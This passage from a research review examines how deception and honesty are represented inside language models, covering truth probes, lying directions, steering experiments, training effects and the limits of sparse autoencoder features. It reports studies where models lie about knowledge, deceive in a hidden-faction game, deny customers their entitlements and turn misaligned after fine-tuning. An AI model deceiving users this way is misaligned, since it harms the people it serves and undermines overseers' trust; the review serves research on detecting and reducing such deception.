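The shared component may also consist of several directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes (directions fitted to separate true from false) on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or logical inferences, worked well on others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own earlier answer for one that the user prefers. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so a general truth direction exists.

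However, the model may make little use of that general direction. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model by adding truth directions to its activations. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the log probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions.

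They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model but only 0.62 in the chat model. The probe directions also became less similar. Post-training had thus moved two kinds of honesty further apart inside the model, so their initial overlap doesn't determine how they change together later.

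### Directions for lying

If lying combines knowledge of the truth with a readiness to mislead, it should be possible to measure each part separately. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues looked for both parts in four open models in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). To measure knowledge, they put the same denial, such as "I do not know the answer," after 60 questions that a model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The difference in average activations between the two sets gave a direction that distinguishes false denials from true ones. To measure readiness to mislead, they compared the model's activations when it played deceptive characters with those when it played honest ones.

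They then tested both directions on identically worded replies to hazardous questions. Some replies were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and others were honest.

| Model | Knowledge direction (AUROC) | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

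The knowledge direction clearly beat random directions in two models and narrowly beat them in a third, but did not beat them in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. In Llama, the main character-based directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, which random directions also reached. The character-based directions responded mostly to the wording of a denial. However, adding one of them to Llama's activations in 27 role-play scenarios cut the rate at which the model disclosed an unfavourable fact from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no such effect.

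This gives some support for a shared truth component alongside a separate tendency to mislead. The evidence for the truth component is limited because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly track their topics. The character-based direction may not be specific to deception either. A direction built from sycophantic rather than deceptive characters transferred slightly better between Llama's datasets, excluding the one of hazardous questions (0.936 against 0.917).

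Wording may also explain a result in which a model's representation of deception seems to reverse. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations and tested them on other kinds of lies. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, five types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 in a Mistral model, far below chance. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to fabrications. But Al Zami and colleagues point out that in nearly all the lies in this dataset, the model says it doesn't know, whereas in most of the honest answers it claims knowledge. In Llama, checking whether a reply denied knowledge separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. A probe that associates lies with confident assertions would therefore rate the honest answers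 as more deceptive than the lies. The layer matters too, since one of Al Zami and colleagues' probes scored 0.109 at layer 20 of Llama and 0.936 at layer 40.

The lies a model tells on instruction partly resemble those it tells unprompted. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the spontaneous condition, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The directions for the two conditions, taken from the model's responses at layer 35, had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance.

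The two kinds of deception could still be trained separately despite an overlap of that size. The formula for cancelling spillover implies that lowering one while holding the other fixed would take a shift 11% to 17% longer than an uncorrected one. A developer might want this to stop a model from lying to customers without making it unable to write a dishonest character.

Luikham also steered the model. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for deception, and directions taken from the last token of the prompt worked best:

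| Spontaneous scenarios | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

Luikham found that adding a direction increased deception and subtracting it reduced deception. This is consistent with honesty and deception being opposite ends of a single axis, but the experiment cannot distinguish that arrangement from the others because it counts an answer as honest when its deception score is low. At the last prompt token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost orthogonal, with similarities of 0.052 and 0.008 at layer 35. If they are also almost orthogonal in layers 19 to 32, where Luikham applied the steering, then two nearly unrelated directions can produce the same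 change in behaviour.

### Features with "deception" in their labels

Researchers have also steered individual features whose labels mention deception, with conflicting results. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied Qwen3-4B with a transcoder, which imitates part of a layer's computation using a sparse list of features. They gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden and then asked for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if the model withheld the word.

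Lim and colleagues identified 112 relevant features and steered the ten that appeared most often. Weakening the ten made the model reveal the secret word in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it. But it also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it, which is the opposite of what a deception feature should do. Some success was likely because Lim and colleagues had kept a feature only if steering it had already changed a reply. Keeping a secret on request is also closer to following instructions than to lying, since a model could say openly that it will not share the word.

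Features labelled as deception-related are often inactive when a model lies strategically. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which each secretly led one faction and could win by claiming to belong to the other. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, dictionary features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the features the researchers examined, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

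DeLeeuw and colleagues then adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. None of these adjustments stopped the model from lying about its faction, even at the minimum setting, although the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas. They describe the work as preliminary, and some models played as few as two games. A feature for stories about betrayal need not have any role when the model itself tells a lie, which could explain the failure. The most influential features in Lim and colleagues' experiment concerned secrets and obscured information, so features related to secrecy may be better ones to test, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

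A larger dictionary does not necessarily isolate deception, either. Moustafa and colleagues trained the same probes on Gemma-2-27B's raw activations and on 131,072 dictionary features. Across four kinds of lie, the simplest probe had an average AUROC of 0.50 on the activations and 0.48 on the dictionary features. Probes trained and tested within a single dataset, using the model's reaction to a follow-up question about deception, averaged 0.77 with either input. Both inputs contained information about lying, but it differed between kinds of lie, and the dictionary did not provide a signal common to them.

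A direction for deception may also help a model recognise deception, which an honest model needs to do too. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for deception. They measured whether the model classified an honest transcript as deceptive, and how deceptive its own new answers were on a scale from 1 to 10.

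On transcripts like those used to find the direction, steering changed the model's judgement by up to 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. On new role-play scenarios, the largest change was 0.35 times that gap. The model's own answers changed by at most 1.4 points in one set of scenarios and 1.3 in the other. In the sycophancy tests, one steering setting raised the rated sycophancy of the answers from about 1 to above 9, but it shifted the model's judgement in the opposite direction and made its answers much less coherent.

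Luikham's much larger effects may come from using a bigger model or from taking directions at the end of the prompt, whereas Bajwa and Poesio took theirs from the response. Bajwa and Poesio also steered only prompts that started without the behaviour, and rated just 24 answers per setting. Their results show that changing how a model judges deception is not enough to change how much it deceives, but they don't rule out a direction that controls lying.

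### Removing deception features and retraining

If deception rested on a few isolated features, removing them should eliminate it without harming anything else. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tested this on DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true and 1,000 deceptive statements. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders on two layers to find features that responded more strongly to the deceptive statements, removed up to 50 of them, and then fine-tuned the model for five epochs on the deceptive statements alone. Kapelko repeated this cycle ten times.

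The deception score fell sharply after each removal and recovered during each round of fine-tuning. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten cycles. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with its general abilities.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, that removing some features did not prevent the model from relearning them. Recovery is expected after training a model to reproduce deceptive statements. The score is also indirect. It divides a feature's highest activation on deceptive text by its average activation on true text, so a feature that rarely fires can score highly whatever it represents. Most of the rise in perplexity occurred during fine-tuning, which might have caused it without any removal. Kapelko acknowledges that the experiment lacked a comparison in which random features were removed.

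An experiment on DistilGPT-2 can show that a small network is able to rebuild a pattern of text after losing some of the features involved. It is a poor test of lying, because the model knows few facts reliably and was not trained as an assistant, so its false statements may not contradict anything it represents as true. The experiment also did not measure honesty. Rising perplexity indicates general damage, but does not show whether honest answers would have become more or less common.

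### Features that protect and features that drive

Some of the best evidence against placing honesty and deception on a single scale comes from work on alignment more broadly. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined versions of GPT-4o that had developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice. Earlier OpenAI work had found features for misaligned personas that became more active after this training. The new experiments examined the 1,000 dictionary features whose activity had fallen the most.

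Strengthening several of these features made the misaligned models behave well again. The most effective feature, which was also the one that had weakened most, normally activates at the start of the assistant's replies and on clear, explanatory text. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But many of the most effective features did little to make the original model misaligned when the researchers suppressed them. The misaligned-persona features, by contrast, caused misalignment when strengthened and reduced it when suppressed. OpenAI suggests that the persona features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it.

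A single quantity with a threshold could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever some quantity $z$ is above 0, and $z$ is −3 in the original model and +1 after fine-tuning. An assistant feature that moves $z$ by 2 can restore good behaviour in the fine-tuned model by taking $z$ from +1 to −1. Suppressing that feature in the original model only raises $z$ from −3 to −1, which has no visible effect. A persona feature that moves $z$ by 4 can push either model across the threshold. The experiments used one fixed steering strength, so they don't exclude this possibility. Stronger suppression of the assistant features should eventually cause misalignment if a single quantity controls behaviour, but not if those features only protect against misalignment.

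It is still natural to read the evidence as pointing to two mechanisms, one protective and one harmful. If so, developers could strengthen the protective features, suppress the harmful ones, or do both, with different side effects. OpenAI measured misalignment in general, so it is uncertain whether honesty has the same structure. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models tended to be more honest when they reasoned before answering, and that deceptive answers were easier to disrupt than honest ones. This asymmetry could reflect separate mechanisms, or a single axis on which honesty is the more stable end.

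### Changes in honesty and lying under training

Steering and probing can show how a model arranges its features, but only training experiments can show whether honesty and deception have to change together. The theoretical case for a harmful link rests on the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formal mechanism for this effect, treating a model's behaviour as a combination of personas that shift when training constrains their combined behaviour. Such a mechanism would make deception easier to elicit with a suitable prompt, but wouldn't necessarily make the model deceive more often without one.

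*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) offers the clearest separation of the ability to deceive from the tendency to deceive. In its test, a model plays a customer-service agent for a company that would prefer not to give customers what they are owed. Before each conversation, the model must show that it knows what the customer is entitled to, so a later false denial cannot come from ignorance. The test records how often the agent lies and how often its lies succeed, which generally means that the customer doesn't notice the lie and goes without the remedy.

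Fine-tuning for honesty significantly reduced lying when the agent had an incentive to lie. Training on data graded for deception did not significantly change how often the agent lied under that incentive, but it did make lies more successful in conversations without the incentive. The success rate counts only conversations that contain a lie, so it can be based on few cases. Even so, the result suggests that training can make an agent better at lying while it lies about as often as before, which would be hard to explain if a single variable controlled both.

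Other training results show the tendencies moving in opposite directions. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to show antisocial traits. Those trained for narcissism told more deceptive lies than the original models (an average of 1.62 against 1.03) and scored lower on prosocial honesty (1.81 against 2.41). In the original models, the corresponding rates were 34.3% for deceptive lies and 80.3% for prosocial honesty. These add up to more than 100%, so the two measures are not just two ways of counting the same answers.

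A model can also make deceptive claims more often without getting any better at knowing the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared two Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction. The share of answers making a positive claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the true answer was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown. In the unknown cases, the models had no truth to conceal, so the change looks more like indifference to evidence than skilled lying.

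Evidence that the ability to deceive rises with ordinary training is harder to interpret. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that Llama models trained to follow instructions were better at deceiving on request than their base versions. But that training improves many kinds of requested behaviour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of honesty training. Teaching a model to lie is also an imperfect way to study strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that fine-tuning may produce a reflex, such as giving a false answer to a certain cue, instead of a strategy based on what someone else believes.

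The experiments show that training can make a model more honest without making it deceive more often, because honesty training in the customer-service experiment reduced lying. The evidence about the model's ability to deceive is less conclusive. Models do seem to use a representation of the truth when they lie, so training that improves this representation could make them better liars. The evidence neither establishes nor rules out that honesty training must have this effect.

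To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to be candid about facts it already knows and another to state the same facts without any temptation to lie. They would then measure how accurate each copy is, how often it lies when given an incentive, and how well it lies when instructed to. If both copies became better liars to the same degree, the cause would be their knowledge of the facts or their general practice in answering. If only the copy trained for candour became a better liar, the cause would be the honesty training. If that copy instead became less able to lie even on request, while its factual accuracy stayed the same, the result would favour the view that honesty and deception are opposite ends of one direction.

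## Whether sparse dictionary features are the model's own units

Most of the overlaps researchers have measured inside language models are between entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. These overlaps help predict the effects of training only if the entries match features the model itself uses. If they don't, two entries may overlap because of how the autoencoder works, even though the features behind them are separate.

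*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties that a dictionary of the model's own units would have. It would be unique, so that training the autoencoder again gives the same entries. It would be complete, with no features missing. Its entries would be atomic, meaning that none breaks down into simpler ones.

### The case for dictionary features

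In 2023, Anthropic researchers argued in the Transformer Circuits Thread that neurons are too polysemantic to be natural units for human understanding. According to Cammarata, a rater in that study scored the interpretability of a small model's neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Dictionary entries were much easier to interpret.

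Dictionary entries also do well in automated tests on larger models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each entry from the texts that activate it. A second model then used the description to predict whether new text would activate the entry. For one common type of autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, these predictions were right about 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

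Some entries also have strong, specific effects. Restoring a single assistant feature made OpenAI's misaligned versions of GPT-4o behave well again, and researchers can use entries to make a model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. But an entry with a clear description and a strong effect may combine several features, or cover only part of one.

### Splitting and absorption

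Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides one entry into several. Leask and colleagues describe an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, that a larger dictionary split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded plain text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate entries for words starting with a lower-case "l" and words starting with a capital "L" in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B.

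Splitting does little harm by itself, because researchers can find the parts and treat them as a group. But it makes the number of entries depend on the dictionary's size, which researchers choose. Deceptiveness could be one entry in a small dictionary and twenty in a large one, even though the model is the same.

Absorption is a bigger problem. A general dictionary entry fails to fire in some cases where its feature is present, because a more specific entry already encodes that feature. Chanin and colleagues proved that the sparsity penalty favors absorption even when the true features have orthogonal directions.

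Their proof uses two features with orthogonal directions of length 1. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for the word "short". Every token with the second feature also has the first. The autoencoder has two entries, with coefficients

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot h\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot h),$$

and rebuilds the activations as $\hat{h} = z_1 f_1 + z_2 (f_2 + \delta f_1)$. The number $\delta$ runs from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for complete absorption.

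| Token | $h$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $\hat{h}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| another word starting with S | $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| "short" | $f_1 + f_2$ | $1 - \delta$ | 1 | $f_1 + f_2$ |
| a word with neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is exact for every value of $\delta$. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the average sum of the coefficients, which is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

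where $p_{11}$ is how often both features occur and $p_{10}$ is how often the first occurs alone. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, the general feature was present in 25% of cases and the specific one in 5%, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The sum falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. Since the reconstruction error is zero either way, training favours $\delta = 1$, and the entry for "starts with S" never fires on "short".

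The sum of the coefficients falls even when the second entry's direction is kept from growing longer as $\delta$ rises. Many training programs fix every direction at length 1, and the coefficients for "short" then sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

After complete absorption, the two entries have an overlap of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, although the model's features are orthogonal. A shift of length 1 along the second entry's direction raises both features by 0.71. A researcher who trusted the dictionary would conclude that strengthening "short" must also strengthen "starts with S", although a shift along $f_2$ would leave "starts with S" unchanged.

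Two specific entries can also overlap because both have absorbed part of the same general feature. If their directions are $a + \delta p$ and $b + \delta p$, with $a$, $b$ and $p$ orthogonal, their overlap is $\delta^2/(1 + \delta^2)$. A $\delta$ of about 0.51 gives 0.209, the average overlap that Minegishi and colleagues found between insecure-code and toxic entries in Gemma 2 2B. Nobody has shown that absorption produced that figure. If it did, fine-tuning on insecure code could still spread harm, but it would do so by directly strengthening a general feature present in both kinds of text.

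Chanin and colleagues found a real case in the third layer of Gemma 2 2B. One entry fired on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", where an entry for that word fired instead. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial letter, about a fifth of the main entry's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the letter's direction. Removing the "short" entry affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other entry. Once the researchers had subtracted the letter's direction from the entry, removing the entry no longer had a significant effect.

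Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general entry doesn't fire at all and a single other entry clearly dominates. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In a toy network where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general entry still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

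Researchers can check first letters against a spelling list, but they have no such list for dispositions. An entry for deception could fire on most examples of deception but miss lies about prices if an entry for price negotiations had absorbed them. This might partly explain why the deception-labelled entries that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined stayed inactive during most of a model's lies.

### Hedging

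A dictionary that is too small distorts directions in another way, because an entry takes on part of the direction of a correlated feature that has no entry of its own. Chanin and other co-authors later named this hedging, and Korznikov and colleagues list it among the known defects of sparse autoencoders.

Suppose a dictionary has an entry for feature 1 but none for feature 2, and the two directions are orthogonal. The entry fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. Let $q_1$ be the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present, and $q_0$ its probability when feature 1 is absent. The autoencoder's fixed offset $c$ supplies the average amount of feature 2 in the absence of feature 1, which is $q_0 f_2$. The entry then has to supply the rest of the average when feature 1 appears, so the direction with the smallest squared error is

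$$d = f_1 + (q_1 - q_0)\,f_2 .$$

If feature 2 is present half the time when feature 1 is present and a tenth of the time when it is absent, then $d = f_1 + 0.4 f_2$, which has an overlap of 0.37 with the missing feature. The coefficient on $f_2$ is negative if the features tend to exclude each other, and zero only if they are independent.

Co-occurrence in the data can therefore make dictionary entries overlap even if the features are orthogonal in the model. Some overlap that looks learned may be an effect of hedging. A wider dictionary should show less hedging because it has room for more of the missing features. But wider dictionaries had more absorption, so changing the size may reduce one distortion and increase the other.

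### Missing entries and composite entries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving entries between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They trained eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They then added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. An entry that lowered the error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it duplicated information already there.

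Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the entries by cosine similarity. An entry with no counterpart above 0.7 similarity in the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fired on "make sure", and on text that activated it, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, twice the increase for the larger dictionary.

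Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 entries to 1.14 with 98,304. A rare disposition could easily have no entry in any of these dictionaries.

Other entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries in a smaller one, which suggests they were combinations. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six entries can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine entries, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so a dictionary with enough entries will tend to learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

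To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions by combining an average of about four from a list of 2,304 simpler ones. These approximations explained 55% of the variance. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time.

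The 55% is far more than chance would produce. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional layers, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of the variance of a random vector. Fitting the directions to the data would raise that figure, but probably not to anywhere near 55%. The other 45% might contain something specific to each entry or reflect the small size of the second dictionary.

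The simpler directions closely resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. This supports the view that entries in large dictionaries combine entries from small ones. The small dictionaries' entries are not necessarily atomic, though, because small dictionaries are incomplete and may merge correlated features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and remain uncertain whether a single correct set of units exists.

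### Random seeds and random baselines

Even with the size fixed, a dictionary depends on the random values its training starts from. Korznikov and colleagues cite a test by Paulo and Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same activations from different starting points. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of roughly 131,000 entries had a counterpart in another run. The language model was the same each time, so a rotation between models cannot explain the mismatch.

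An entry that appears in only one run may still match a real feature. If a layer has far more features than the dictionary has entries, each run could find a different subset. Korznikov and colleagues ruled out this explanation in a synthetic experiment by giving the dictionary exactly as many entries as there were features. They placed 3,200 invented features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and trained four kinds of autoencoder.

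When all features were equally common, three of the four explained roughly two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features. The layer had 32 features per dimension, far more than most estimates suggest for a language model, so these figures do not apply directly to language models. But a dictionary can give a good reconstruction even when most of its directions are wrong.

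For real models, nobody knows the right directions, so Korznikov and colleagues built dictionaries that could not have learned them properly. In one version, they fixed every entry's direction at a random starting value. In another, they fixed the part that decides when each entry fires. In a third, directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting values. Their headline comparison was:

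| Test | Fully trained dictionary | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting when an entry fires from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for changing one fact while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features, because among tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance.

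A cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets training determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length in the third version, but that is not enough to reach a chosen feature. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 evenly scattered directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with any given feature, and training could raise that to at most 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues also used starting directions drawn to match the spread of the activations, which may have put some entries closer to features.

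Dictionaries performed worse when their directions were completely random and stayed fixed. One type explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts. Trained dictionaries therefore learn something about the activations. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

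### Dominant and duplicated entries

Average scores can also hide differences between entries. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) require a useful set of units to match concepts and entries one to one, leave no entries unused, and have only a few active on each input. They then tested more than 600 autoencoders, with special attention to the entries that account for most of the activation. In a typical dictionary with thousands of entries, the ten that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation.

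Their test gave a language model an entry's description and three passages, and asked it to rank the passages by how strongly they activate the entry. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven autoencoder types did not show it. Ideally, though, the model would do better on the dominant entries, because they have the most influence on any analysis that uses the dictionary.

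Zhang and Wang also found that, in the median dictionary, a dominant entry had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active entry, counting pairs of directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Some duplicates came from what they call sharding, in which several entries represent the same direction but fire in different contexts.

In a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, for example, one entry fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in the test text they fired 316 and 57 times and only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the activations where neither entry was active. Both additions raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61).

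The overlap of 0.74 here may arise because the autoencoder has split one feature by context, although an overlap that high would normally suggest strong interference between two features. If so, a developer who tried to strengthen the first entry while holding the second fixed would be trying to change and preserve the same feature. Zhang and Wang found that, among pairs of entries with closely aligned directions, 21.5% fired mostly in separate places. In another 15.3%, one entry fired mostly where the other did too.

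### Neurons as the rival candidate

Neurons avoid some of these problems. They are part of the model, so their number doesn't depend on a researcher's choice, and analysing them leaves no reconstruction error. The main objection to using them was that a behaviour seemed to involve too many neurons, each doing too many things.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tests the first part of that objection on grammar. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between verb forms, such as "are" and "is" after "The parents". The researchers scored every neuron by its estimated influence on this choice and kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. They held everything outside the circuit at its average value. If the circuit is sufficient, the model should still prefer the right verb as strongly as before. In the reverse test, they held the circuit at its average value,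 which should remove the preference.

A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, passed both tests almost perfectly and was about as small as those built from dictionary entries. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used a layer's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating influence closed the remaining gap.

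A small circuit can still share its neurons with other behaviours, and choosing a verb form is a much simpler task than being honest across many situations. Tigges and colleagues found that a Qwen model processing general text needed only the strongest 7.8% of its neuron activations on each token. Switching off the rest raised its prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

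How much unrelated behaviours overlap inside a model depends on what each neuron does. In Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, most neurons had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had several more specific ones.

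If language models work the same way, a shortage of neurons would mainly cause related behaviours to share them. Training a small model to stop telling one kind of lie might then change how it tells other kinds, without affecting its French. Wider models would have more separate parts for training to act on. But these findings are about what activates neurons in an image model, and nobody has yet measured such spillover in fine-tuning.

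The wider claims are in dispute. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, relays Stanford University researcher Chris Potts's objection that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, was also sceptical, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that whether neurons are clear and whether a model uses superposition are separate questions, so clear neurons would not rule out superposition.

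Shone and Dunlap show that a neuron can have a clear function and still connect unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Because it does the same thing in both cases, it contributes one concept at a time, which fits their finding that mixtures of unrelated concepts are rare.

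Training could still carry an effect from one fact to the other. Let $a(x)$ be the neuron's activation on input $x$ and $w$ its fixed output vector. If a training step on $x$ changes only $w$, the neuron's contribution on another input $x'$ changes by

$$-\eta\,a(x)\,a(x')\,g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the contribution. The step therefore affects the Gospel whenever the neuron fires there, even though the two prompts have little else in common. Changing when the neuron fires could separate them, since that depends on the input. Ordinary training changes both.

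However, a fact does not depend on a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented related concepts. A training step that disturbs one of them may therefore have little effect on the answer. A disposition may also be distributed across many neurons, in which case training would act on the group as a unit.

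Shone and Dunlap's comparison of fine-tuned models with the originals bears more directly on training. They included models with emergent misalignment or hidden triggers, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This suggests that training often works by changing how a model uses its existing parts. If so, a new disposition would come with whatever else those parts do.

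### From activations to weights

Even a perfect dictionary would describe activations, whereas gradient descent changes weights. As in the two-factor formula, a training step $-\eta\,g x^{\top}$ has an output side $g$ and an input side $x$. An entry for the layer's output has a direction that can be compared with $g$, but the entry doesn't specify which inputs will trigger the change. Two training runs could strengthen the same entry, one only in legal questions and the other everywhere.

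Parameter decomposition responds to this problem by dividing the weights themselves. In its simplest form, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of components,

$$A = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where component $c$ detects the direction $v_c$ in the input and writes the direction $u_c$ to the output. The components have to add up to the original weights. The method also looks for components of which the model needs only a few on any given input. It checks this by removing the apparently unnecessary ones and testing whether the output stays the same.

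Such components fit the way training works. Projecting a gradient step onto component $c$, with both of its directions scaled to length 1, gives

$$-\eta\,(u_c \cdot g)(v_c \cdot x).$$

A step therefore pushes on a component only if the training input contains what the component detects and the error depends on what it writes. The overlap between two components is also a product, $(u_c \cdot u_d)(v_c \cdot v_d)$. If both pairs of directions overlap by 0.2, the components overlap by only 0.04.

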